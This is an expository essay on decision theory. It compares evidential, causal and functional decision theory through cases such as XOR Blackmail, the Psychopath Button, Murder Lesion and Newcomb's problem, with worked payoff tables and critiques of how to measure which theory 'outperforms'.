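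Paying can't change the coin, but EDT recommends it. To show this without depending on a disputed view about uncertainty over one's place in time, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin, which makes one light dim and the other bright. Suppose John sees a dim red light, and imagine 2,000 people in his position who would pay and 2,000 who would refuse:

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
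| See a dim red light and face torture | 945 | 900 |
| See a dim red light and go free | 145 | 100 |
| Chance of torture, given a dim red light | 86.7% | 90% |
| Total facing torture | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Paying makes red lights more common for everyone, so each one becomes weaker evidence of torture. An EDT follower pays $1 or $2 for this drop of 3.3 percentage points in the probability of torture, if avoiding torture is worth more than about $60 to him. Followers of CDT and FDT keep their money.

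Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone who pays a company that predicts migraines to send her false warnings as well, so that each warning worries her less. EDT wouldn't recommend buying those extra warnings in advance. But John's paying now is evidence that he also paid in an earlier round, which makes the light in front of him less alarming.

They think the case turns the "why ain'cha rich" argument against EDT, since payers face torture as often as refusers and have less money. An evidentialist could answer that payers escape more often among people who see a dim red light. But that is only because paying has added 90 people to that group, 45 of whom were going free anyway. The same answer sounds better after XOR Blackmail, where refusers who get the letter lose $999,000 more than payers who get it. In Torture, the payers' advantage disappears when we count everyone who sees a red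 light, whether dim or bright.

Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR Blackmail also supports Lewis's accusation but that Torture supports it better. Torture involves only John's ordinary knowledge of how he would behave, and he directly tampers with the signal that worries him. The tickle defence fails because the relevant evidence is what he chooses, not what he feels inclined to choose. They acknowledge that requiring choices to be ratifiable would plausibly change EDT's advice, but reject this requirement because it sometimes rules out every option.

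Ahmed reserves the ostrich comparison for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him, but say that EDT's advice to John is a mistake whatever we call it.

A follower of EDT may also pay to avoid information in a version of Newcomb's problem. She pays $1 not to learn what is in the opaque box before choosing, because if she knew, she would take both boxes, as she does when both are transparent. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than John's case, because her ignorance prevents a later choice that she currently considers bad, while John faces no such choice.

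The dispute that the dim and bright lights avoid also affects XOR Blackmail if the predictor makes her forecast by simulating the homeowner. Treutlein (2017) points out in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that someone reading the letter then can't tell whether she is the real homeowner or the simulation. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation, and 1 percent of houses have termites. On one view, the homeowner should consider only whether someone in her position would read the letter at least once. That is certain with or without termites, so her credence in them stays at 1 percent whatever she chooses, and EDT tells her to refuse. On another view, she should give more weight to possibilities in which she reads the letter twice, once as the simulation and once in reality. Her credence in termites is then about 0.5 percent if she pays and 2 percent if she refuses.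 The difference is worth about $14,800 to her, so EDT still tells her to pay.

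## What if the choice reveals something about your character or your brain?

In 2007, Andy Egan published counterexamples to CDT in which the agent's choice is a sign of some fact about her, and that fact determines whether the choice turns out well. Nobody predicts what she will do. *Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses two of these cases, the Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion. FDT's answer to both depends on how the fact about the agent is connected to her reasoning, which the stories don't specify.

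### The Psychopath Button

The agent would like to press the button and kill all psychopaths. But she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Schwarz assumes that she can't now control whether she is a psychopath, so pressing wouldn't turn her into one.

The story gives no payoffs. Suppose that refraining is worth 0 to her, and that pressing is worth 10 if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is. Suppose also that 95 percent of people who press are psychopaths, compared with 1 percent of people who refrain, and that she starts out 95 percent sure that she will refrain. Her credence that she is a psychopath is then

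0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.057.

Under EDT, she calculates the value of pressing by supposing that she presses, which makes it 95 percent likely that she is a psychopath. Pressing is then worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85, so she refrains. Under CDT, she uses her current credence of 0.057 that she is a psychopath. Pressing is then worth 0.943 × 10 − 0.057 × 90 = 4.3, so CDT at first recommends it.

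Egan objected that this is irrational, because nobody should choose the option that she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome, and an agent who is about to press confidently expects to die. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds Egan's cases compelling and outlines a new theory that reaches Egan's verdicts on them while staying as close to CDT as it can. Ahmed (2010), himself a critic of CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if the familiar Newcomb-type cases don't refute CDT, then Egan's don't either.

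Joyce answers that the agent should keep deliberating until she reaches equilibrium. As she leans toward pressing, she becomes more confident that she is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. The two options tie when her credence that she is a psychopath reaches 0.1. With the figures above, this happens when she is about 9.6 percent confident that she will press. Levinstein and Soares think this gets the case "close to right", since she almost always refrains. But they note that she may still let the toss of a heavily biased coin decide, and so sometimes press.

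This is a generous assessment. Suppose the correlation is perfect, so that all psychopaths press and nobody else does. She presses with probability 0.1 and loses 90 whenever she does, for an average loss of 9. If dying is ten times as bad, at −900, she presses only about 1.1 percent of the time, but her average loss rises to about 9.9.

### Can an algorithm make someone a psychopath?

Levinstein and Soares say it is less clear how to represent the button for a follower of FDT, and they see several options. On the reading they find most natural, being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various circumstances. The agent's decision algorithm determines how she would act, so it also determines whether she is a psychopath. Her graph has arrows from FDT(P,G) to both her act and her being a psychopath.

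She then reasons that if her algorithm returned "press", she would be a psychopath and the button would kill her. Pressing is worth −90 and refraining is worth 0, so she refrains. She doesn't need to revise her credences in stages or check whether her choice is ratifiable.

Levinstein and Soares grant that people may be born psychopaths or not, and that pressing a button can't change this. But they claim that if psychopathy is a set of dispositions, it depends subjunctively on what the person decides, just as a prediction made before her birth could. A follower of CDT can accept their definition of psychopathy and still disagree about what to do. She will say that her dispositions were in place before she reached the button, and she will hold them fixed when she compares her options.

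FDT(P,G) stands for what the procedure returns in this one decision, whereas psychopathy affects behavior in many situations. For the second arrow to be correct, supposing that she would press must also change what she would do elsewhere. Levinstein and Soares say that someone who would not perform an act in certain circumstances is also not the kind of person who performs similar acts in similar circumstances. That is plausible if only indifference to other people's deaths could lead her to press. It is less plausible if she could decide to press after weighing the lives of the psychopaths against those of their future victims, because the same reasoning might never lead her to harm anyone in ordinary life.

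"Cheating Death in Damascus" mentions an alternative in a footnote, in which psychopathy partly controls the agent's actions by bypassing her reasoning. Her algorithm then does not affect whether she is a psychopath. Suppose her reasoning is equally likely to be in charge whether or not she is one. When it is in charge, a follower of FDT uses her original credence of 0.057 that she is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 4.3 and she presses.

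Both readings have the same payoffs and original credences, so FDT's advice changes only because the graph does. An agent who gave each reading a credence of one half would average the two results. If her reasoning were always in charge, pressing would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 4.3 = −42.9, and she would refrain.

The second reading is also hard to reconcile with the story's premise that the agent is confident only a psychopath would press. If FDT recommends pressing, its followers press whenever their reasoning determines their choice, and most of those who do so are not psychopaths, though the statistic could still be true of everyone else.

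### Murder Lesion

In Egan's original version of Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 because he always finds out, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot, but she knows that a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it.

Egan reported that he and the people he asked had a clear intuition that she shouldn't shoot. Armendt doubts that the intuition is reliable. He thinks people reach it by deliberating for one step and then stopping. They notice that a shooter probably has the lesion, so shooting looks bad. But someone who therefore decides not to shoot probably doesn't have the lesion, and this makes shooting look good again. Nothing in the story explains why deliberation should end after the first step. (Joyce suggested that the intuition might come from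 loss aversion or from how the problem is framed, but Armendt prefers his own explanation.)

*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a later version by Joyce, in which Alfred is a despot and the agent cares only about whether shooting him would leave her fellow citizens better off. She is a random member of a population in which 20 percent have the lesion, which strengthens their nerve and makes their hands shake. Among people with the lesion, 80 percent shoot, and they always miss. Among those without it, 10 percent shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30 because Alfred takes his anger out on the country, a hit is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0.

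Out of 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Don't shoot | 40 | 720 | 760 |

Two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. EDT therefore values shooting at (2/3) × (−30) + (1/3) × 10, or about −16.7, so a follower of EDT doesn't shoot.

A follower of CDT starts with a credence of 0.2 that she has the lesion. Shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she leans toward it. This is evidence that she has the lesion, and shooting begins to look worse. If *q* is her credence that she has the lesion, the options are tied when

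−30q + 10(1 − q) = 0, or q = 0.25.

Levinstein and Soares conclude that she will shoot with a probability of 25 percent, however strong the correlation between shooting and the lesion is. They have confused two probabilities here. The payoffs fix her equilibrium credence that she has the lesion at 0.25, but her credence that she will shoot also depends on how strongly shooting indicates the lesion. In the table, the probability of the lesion is 2/3 for someone who shoots and 1/19 for someone who doesn't. If *s* is her credence that she will shoot, and these two figures stay the same while she deliberates, then

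(2/3)s + (1/19)(1 − s) = 0.25,

which gives s = 9/28, or about 0.32. A perfect correlation would guarantee that the two probabilities are equal, because having the lesion and shooting would then go together, but with Joyce's frequencies they differ.

Levinstein and Soares consider a nearly perfect correlation "to bring out the severity of the problem". If a follower of CDT shoots a quarter of the time and nearly always misses, she averages 0.25 × (−30) = −7.5, whereas someone who never shoots gets 0. They say it seems irrational to do predictably worse than people who never shoot. With the frequencies in Joyce's story, she would average 9/28 × (−16.7), or about −5.4.

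Neither average could hold for a representative group of CDT followers. With a perfect correlation, a quarter of the group can shoot only if a quarter has the lesion, but in the story only 20 percent do. Joyce's frequencies lead to a similar conflict. If 9/28 of 1,000 people shot and two-thirds of those had the lesion, about 214 shooters would have the lesion, but only 200 people in the group have it.

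The conflict arises because the agent at equilibrium thinks she is more likely to shoot than the average person, 32 percent compared with 24, and so more likely to have the lesion. That may be reasonable for one unusual person, but if people who reason as she does have the lesion as often as everyone else, they can't all be more likely than average to have it. To find out how they would fare, we need to know how the lesion affects what they do.

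### How does the lesion reach the trigger?

One might draw FDT's graph by replacing the act in CDT's graph with FDT(P,G), with an arrow from the lesion to FDT(P,G). Intervening on FDT(P,G) would then leave the lesion unchanged, and FDT would face the same instability as CDT. Levinstein and Soares recognise that this would be awkward for them, because they attribute CDT's failures to its neglect of subjunctive dependence, and here FDT would fail in the same way even though it accounts for that dependence.

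"Cheating Death in Damascus" rejects this graph because FDT(P,G) is a fixed function. Given the same inputs, it returns the same act in every brain, and a lesion can't change that any more than it can change the sum of two numbers. A lesion could change the inputs by altering someone's desires, but this agent's desires are given in the problem, and she knows them. So if people with the lesion shoot more often, the lesion must affect something other than what FDT recommends.

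Levinstein and Soares propose one way this could happen. Everyone is born with one of two algorithms. With probability *y*, the first makes its owner shoot regardless of what FDT recommends, and the second makes its owner abstain regardless. With probability 1 − *y*, either algorithm makes its owner follow FDT. A person with the lesion has the shooting algorithm with probability *x* and the abstaining algorithm with probability 1 − *x*. For a person without the lesion, these probabilities are reversed.

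FDT's recommendation matters only in the cases where the agent would follow it. They make up a share 1 − *y* of people with the lesion and the same share of people without it, so the lesion is no more common among them than in the whole population. Recommending "shoot" therefore adds

(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y

to the average payoff, while recommending "abstain" adds nothing. FDT recommends shooting unless *y* is 1, when its advice makes no difference.

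Levinstein and Soares don't check this model against the frequencies in Joyce's story. If FDT recommends shooting, the frequencies require

- with the lesion: xy + (1 − y) = 0.8
- without the lesion: (1 − x)y + (1 − y) = 0.1

Adding these gives 2 − y = 0.9, so *y* would have to be 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. If FDT recommends abstaining, only automatic shooters shoot, and the requirements are xy = 0.8 and (1 − x)y = 0.1, which give y = 0.9 and x = 8/9. But with y = 0.9, shooting adds 0.2, so FDT doesn't recommend abstaining. So in this model, Joyce's frequencies can't describe people who follow FDT.

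They could still describe the rest of the population. Suppose most people abstain when their own reasoning is in charge, which produces the frequencies in the story, and that followers of FDT have the same wiring. Out of 1,000 followers of FDT, there would be:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot automatically | 160 | 80 |
| Abstain automatically | 20 | 640 |
| Do what FDT recommends | 20 | 80 |

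If FDT recommends shooting, the 100 people in the bottom row produce 20 misses and 80 hits, worth 200 in total. The automatic shooters' total is −4,000. The whole group averages −3.8 per person, compared with −4.0 if FDT recommends abstaining.

If an agent knows that she is in the bottom row, her chance of having the lesion is 20 percent whether she shoots or not, so EDT, CDT and FDT all value shooting at 2 and recommend the same choice. This is the tickle defence again, except that she knows how her brain works rather than what she desires.

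If she can't tell which row she is in, EDT and FDT disagree. A follower of EDT doesn't want to shoot, because shooting would suggest that she is an automatic shooter with the lesion. But abstaining doesn't change whether she was born that way, and a group that followed EDT would average −4.0. Abstaining resembles paying the predictor in XOR Blackmail, except that she gives up a benefit instead of handing over money.

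### A lesion that steadies the nerve

The story also suggests a simpler mechanism. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, not everyone has the nerve to pull the trigger, and eight in ten people with the lesion "can bring themselves to shoot". Suppose people shoot only if they first decide to, but many who decide to shoot lose their nerve. Joyce's frequencies would then measure how often people who decide to shoot go through with it.

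Among 1,000 people whose reasoning concludes "shoot", 160 would shoot and miss, 80 would shoot and hit, and the other 760 would fail to pull the trigger. Their average payoff would be

0.16 × (−30) + 0.08 × 10 = −4.

If their reasoning concluded "abstain", nobody would shoot and they would all get 0. So FDT recommends abstaining. It still treats the lesion as independent of what the algorithm returns, but now the lesion affects whether anyone carries out the decision, and most of those who go through with it will miss.

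| How the lesion works | Gain if FDT recommends "shoot" | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| It affects which automatic behaviour a person is born with (y = 0.9) | 0.2 | Shoot |
| It helps people carry out a decision to shoot | −4 | Abstain |

On the second account, CDT also recommends abstaining if the agent is choosing between intentions. Forming the intention to shoot causes a miss twice as often as a hit, and she can work this out without treating her choice as evidence about her brain. Bales's claim that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions is plausible in this case.

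Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that filling in the details differently can produce different problems with different correct answers, and say that as far as they can tell, none of them causes trouble for FDT. The steady-nerve account is consistent with that, since FDT gives the answer that Egan's informants favoured. But Murder Lesion is a poor test of FDT, because the stated probabilities and payoffs don't determine what FDT advises, and a supporter can choose the graph after seeing which answer it gives.

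### Is it an excuse to say the lesion is outside FDT's control?

In the model with automatic shooters, followers of FDT who shoot do much worse than those who don't. In a group of 1,000, 340 shoot and 180 of them have the lesion, so the shooters average about −11.2, while everyone who abstains gets 0. Levinstein and Soares answer that this is due only to factors outside FDT's control, which would be the same whatever a decision theory recommended.

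That sounds like the excuse causal decision theorists make for a two-boxer, that she couldn't help finding box B empty and did the best she could. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Joyce, Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and being given worse options doesn't make a rational agent worse at choosing.

The table shows why the excuse is a good one for the automatic shooters. All 240 of them shoot regardless of what FDT recommends, so telling everyone to abstain would not save any of them from a miss, and the group would lose the 200 that the other shooters gain. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, if the prediction depends on the agent's reasoning, the predictions would have been different had the theory recommended something else. Two-boxers average $11,000, but they would average $990,000 if their theory had recommended one-boxing.

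A causal decision theorist can accept these figures but deny that they matter, because she thinks an agent can no more control the contents of box B than a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds to what the agent will do, which is up to the agent. They also say that dismissing one-boxing as rewarded irrationality begs the question. The same caution applies to their claim that two-boxers, unlike the automatic shooters, have no excuse, since whether someone accepts it depends on whether she already thinks the agent controls the prediction.

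The excuse also weakens the complaint against CDT. Levinstein and Soares criticise its followers for doing worse than people who never shoot, but followers of FDT also do worse, averaging −3.8 instead of 0. The −7.5 that Levinstein and Soares attribute to CDT comes from a graph without automatic shooters. If followers of CDT have the same wiring as followers of FDT, and know it, then concluding that they should shoot gives them no evidence about whether they have the lesion. Their credence stays at 0.2, shooting is still worth 2, and their decision is stable. They shoot whenever their reasoning determines what they do, and they also average −3.8.

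## What does it mean for one decision theory to outperform another?

The table gives the average payoff to followers of each theory in the problems from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, except the Psychopath Button, which has no numerical payoffs. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent faces a twin who follows the same theory, and the payoffs are Yudkowsky and Soares's. The CDT column is for Joyce's version of the theory. The payoffs are calculated on the assumptions that 1 percent of houses in XOR Blackmail have termites and that most people in Murder Lesion shoot or abstain automatically.

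| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Death in Damascus | $0 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Random Coin | $499 | $0 | $499 |
| Death on Olympus | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| XOR Blackmail | −$10,990 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Murder Lesion | −4.0 | −3.8 | −3.8 |

FDT has the best average in every row, but EDT matches it in the top five problems and CDT matches it in the other two. MIRI's *New paper*, the 2017 post that announced the article, claimed that FDT outperforms all earlier theories "in every case". This is an overstatement, and the same post acknowledges that EDT succeeds in the problems where CDT fails.

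The better argument for FDT is that it alone avoids both EDT's losses and CDT's. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a person could also outperform both theories by following CDT on some days and EDT on others. They think FDT is an advance because it outperforms them with one rule.

Other single rules might do as well as FDT. If a follower of EDT chose her plans using the credences she had before any letter arrived, she would refuse to pay in XOR Blackmail, because her willingness to pay would not yet be evidence about termites. She would still take one box in Newcomb's problem. So even a perfect record on the problems in this table wouldn't show that FDT is right about why predictions matter.

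### The taunt and the reply

Long before anyone proposed FDT, evidentialists compared decision theories by how much money their followers made. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), reported that one-boxers taunted two-boxers like him with the question in his title.

Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because by the time they chose, there was no million to take. He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if a good predictor richly rewards people she expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since their irrationality doesn't cause the reward.

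He then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this moral too. To find out, he imagined that the predictor changes sides. She announces that she will now leave the million only for people she expects to make whichever choice EDT calls irrational. There are three possibilities:

- EDT calls one-boxing irrational. The million then goes to people who will one-box, so one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, and EDT recommends it.
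- EDT calls two-boxing irrational. The million then goes to people who will two-box, and EDT recommends two-boxing.
- EDT ranks the choices equally. Neither is then irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

Once an evidentialist learns that a choice comes with a large enough prize, EDT recommends that choice. She can therefore argue that a predictor could not knowingly enrich irrational people, except by surprise, because knowing about the prize would make their choice rational. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently say that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

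### Did everyone have the same opportunities?

To break the standoff, a two-boxer needs a case in which followers of EDT do worse and can't blame the predictor for it. Arntzenius tried to provide one with his betting case. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, calls that case ingenious but, like Ahmed and Price, finds a subtle flaw in it, and he offers a different one.

Wells first explains when wealth is evidence of good choices. In a problem he calls Bluecomb, an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed woman who takes only the opaque box every month makes $1,000,000 a month, while a green-eyed woman who takes both boxes makes $1,000. The blue-eyed woman is richer because of her eye color, and she would make another $1,000 a month if she took both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor scans brains for some neural property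 that one-boxers tend to have, people with that property often get the chance to win $1,000,000, and other people rarely do.

A follower of FDT would reply that eye colour doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, whereas the neural property might. But we don't need to settle this to assess Wells's own case, because there a coin determines what everyone can win.

In Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. Paying has no effect on what is inside. Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box and sets a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free. It is off if the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects her to pay for it. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another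 coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light at no cost, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that everyone looks. Their average payoffs are:

| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Takes it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

Whether the light is on or off, people who pay for the box do better on average than people who take it for free. But overall they do $3,000 worse on average, because the light is on for a quarter of those who pay and three-quarters of those who don't.

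A follower of EDT who looks at the light will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees. She knows this in advance and would rather not, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. On average she loses $1,000 a month. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a month. A follower of FDT does the same, because the output of her algorithm can affect the light but not the coin that filled the box.

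One defence of EDT is that its followers do worse only because they can't commit in advance. If a follower could commit to looking and then taking the box for free, EDT would tell her to do so, and she would earn as much as anyone. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't commit in advance either, yet they still do better, so this inability can't explain why followers of EDT end up poorer.

### Whose long run?

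*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, who have just been on a game show. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes. Their friend Fred saw a million dollars in one box and left the $1,000 in the other. Erica, whose own box was empty, thinks Fred chose badly, although he ended up richer than she did. Chloe asks why, then, Erica's riches should show that Chloe chose badly.

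Erica answers that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence. Two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Gallow notes that Erica agrees with Ahmed on this.

This criterion suggests a reply to Wells. Before anyone sees the light, a follower of EDT expects to pay for the box if she looks, while a follower of CDT expects to take it for free. Their prospects from looking therefore differ, so by Erica's standard they don't face the same choice, and comparing their incomes doesn't show which theory is better. But they expect different things only because they follow different theories. If following EDT leaves someone with worse prospects than her neighbour at the start, that looks like a disadvantage of following EDT. Evidentialists make much the same argument against two-boxers.

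Erica and Chloe then try to agree on how to compare long-run earnings. The predictor in their game is 90 percent reliable, so a one-boxer should find the opaque box full 90 percent of the time and a two-boxer 10 percent of the time.

| How often the box is full | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 10 percent | $100,000 | $101,000 |

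Erica compares the $900,000 she can expect with the $101,000 Chloe can expect. Chloe thinks this is unfair because Erica has a million dollars in front of her far more often. Chloe instead compares the two choices when the contents of the boxes are the same, in which case two-boxing always earns $1,000 more.

Chloe's method has a problem in a game that resembles Death in Damascus. Players choose between a black door and a white door, and $100 is behind whichever door the predictor expected them not to choose. The predictor is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who always chooses black averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by always choosing white with the money in the same places. The same is true with the colours reversed, so both choices are irrational by her method.

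Chloe tries to fix this by evaluating ways of choosing instead of single choices. If she picks each door half the time, the money will be behind each door half the time, and she calculates that she will average $50. Erica points out that this calculation treats Chloe's picks as independent of where the money is. If the predictor can foresee each pick, Chloe will find the money only 20 percent of the time and average $20. The causal equilibrium in Damascus had the same feature, since the agent valued each city at $499.50 but died in whichever one it chose.

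Chloe eventually concludes that long-run wealth creation, not long-run wealth, is a sign of rationality. This sensibly keeps some link between good choices and good results, but it can't settle the argument with FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that a one-boxer creates nothing and leaves $1,000 behind, while a follower of FDT will say that the million is there because of how the one-boxer reasons, and that she should get credit for it.

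Not everyone thinks the link needs an account of expected utility. Lu mentions that Preston Greene discusses rationality and success more generally. On a "success-first" approach like Greene's, philosophers should accept a decision theory because its followers succeed across many problems. That makes it even more important to know how to measure success.

### One blackmailer and three ways to keep score

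Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which FDT does better than both EDT and CDT by one measure and far worse by another. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information within 24 hours unless the agent sends her $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. Because it would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program then notifies the agent by letter.

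Followers of EDT and CDT pay when they get the letter, because paying $1,000 stops a program that would cost them $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this and targets them. A follower of FDT refuses, because if her algorithm returned "pay", she would be a target too. Suppose that 0.09 percent of the time the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay, but never wrongly expects a payer to refuse.

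| What is measured | EDT and CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Loss once the letter has arrived | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss, including people who get no letter | $1,000 | $900 |
| The same average, if someone also fines every follower of FDT $500 | $1,000 | $1,400 |

Among people who have received the letter, followers of EDT and CDT are $999,000 better off. If the comparison includes everyone the blackmailer considered targeting, followers of FDT are ahead by $100, because they rarely get a letter. This lead depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. If she made the mistake 0.11 percent of the time, refusers would lose $1,100 on average and FDT would recommend paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011 percent, which must be a slip, since refusers would then lose only $110 on average.)

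The last row is the position of someone who builds an agent and wants it to do well over its whole life, which Schwarz describes as an engineer's choice of a decision rule. The engineer has to consider everything the agent might meet, including people who dislike the rule it follows. If somebody punishes agents that use FDT, a wise engineer will install another rule, even if FDT does better against blackmailers.

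Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. By that standard, all that matters here is what she should do once she has the letter, and CDT wins easily. He acknowledges that he can't prove this test is better, and that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population than purely selfish followers of CDT.

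Abram Demski, replying to a critic of FDT, defends the population average. In updateless decision theory, he says, the plan that "gets the most utility" is the one with the highest expected value according to the agent's prior, meaning her credences before she observes anything. He thinks nobody should pose a decision problem without a way to predictably put agents into it, and that theories should be judged by how their followers fare in the whole set-up. In the blackmail case, this means comparing $1,000 with $900.

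This makes the standard precise, at least for problems with a single agent, but it doesn't give someone who has already received the letter a reason to care about the standard. The average includes people whom the blackmailer left alone, and she knows she isn't one of them.

A population average can also depend on who else is in the population. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each spend $1,000 to vote and will each receive $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. If all ten are known to follow FDT, they all vote and make $999,000 each. If all ten follow CDT and none of them already expects the rest to vote, they stay home and make nothing. But a lone follower of FDT who knows that the other nine will stay home also makes nothing, so each person's success in the first group depended partly on the other nine following FDT too.

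### Could an engineer change the agent's values instead?

An engineer who wanted an agent that resists blackmail and cooperates with its twin could also get one without FDT. Schwarz suggests keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about. If a proud agent would give up more than $999,000 to avoid giving in to the blackmailer, CDT recommends refusing, and a blackmailer who knows this will usually leave her alone.

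The same approach works in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agent values her twin's winnings as highly as her own. If the twin cooperates, the pair wins $2,000,000 when the agent cooperates and $1,001,000 when she defects. If the twin defects, the pair wins $1,001,000 when the agent cooperates and $2,000 when she defects. Under CDT she therefore cooperates, whatever she expects her twin to do.

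Schwarz thinks evolution may have produced cooperation in this way, by giving people pride and concern for others. His well-designed agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he says such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

A defender of FDT can object that this changes the question, since decision theory takes an agent's aims as given. Replacing the aims of an agent who cares only about her own money doesn't teach her how to make more of it. But the objection also limits what FDT's supporters can infer from the success of FDT agents. If the goal is only to build an agent that ends up rich, then changing its values is a legitimate method, and the agent that ends up richest doesn't have to follow the correct theory of choice.

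### Acts, agents and procedures

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares conflate several standards. They sometimes say that agents who follow FDT get more out of life, sometimes that these agents earn more on average if they face the same problem repeatedly, and sometimes that they do better in expectation, without specifying whose expectation or when. He also finds their paper unclear about whether FDT evaluates acts, agents, or decision procedures.

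MacAskill uses chess to show why this matters. A player wins by checkmate, but someone who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. Players do better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a standard for which acts are right can differ from the best method for choosing acts. EDT and CDT are meant as standards. If FDT's advantage is that people who use it end up richer, then it is a candidate for the best method, and MacAskill finds it odd to treat it as a rival to EDT and CDT.

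Levinstein and Soares say that FDT ranks acts, but the wealth of its followers is evidence about which dispositions are good to have. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is better to be disposed to refuse blackmail and still pay once the letter has arrived, just as they can agree that it is better to be disposed to one-box and still take both boxes. MacAskill proposes using CDT to evaluate everything, including acts and characters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can then be the right act even though it is better to be the kind of person who cooperates. He thinks this captures what is attractive about FDT.

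Yudkowsky and Soares would regard the split as a defect, since FDT makes binding promises unnecessary. They also ask whether a theory of rationality could be correct if a parent would hope to hide it from their daughter, in case she adopted it and did worse.

MacAskill answers that a parent's hopes depend on what the parent knows. In a case like Smoking Lesion, a parent who didn't know whether his daughter had the lesion would hope to learn that she follows EDT, since her abstaining would be good news. If he knew she didn't have it, he would hope that she follows CDT and enjoys smoking. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she follows any other theory.

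The first of these hopes is poor support for EDT, because it only repeats EDT's assumption that good news counts as a reason. The last is harder to dismiss, since persecution would make following FDT a bad idea. MacAskill adds that the best procedure for a real person wouldn't resemble any of the three theories, because nobody has time to calculate the expected utility of every possible act. He relies on rough rules of thumb himself.

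His objection shows that FDT's advice isn't necessarily right just because its followers are richer, though it doesn't refute FDT as a ranking of acts. To complete the argument from wealth, a supporter has to explain why the act the best policy prescribes is also the best act for someone who already knows which situation she is in.

### When is a problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win everywhere. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and followers of FDT would not get the money. They therefore limit their claim to problems they call fair, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

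An example from Schwarz shows why some such condition is necessary. At an imagined dinner, people who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar example, "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make people rich just for following this theory. Newcomb's predictor instead rewards people for what she expects them to do, however they decide. The alphabetical theorist still gets the million, because "one-box" comes before "two-box". So a problem can be fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense and still reward a silly theory. The objection to alphabetical decision theory is that it does poorly on other problems.

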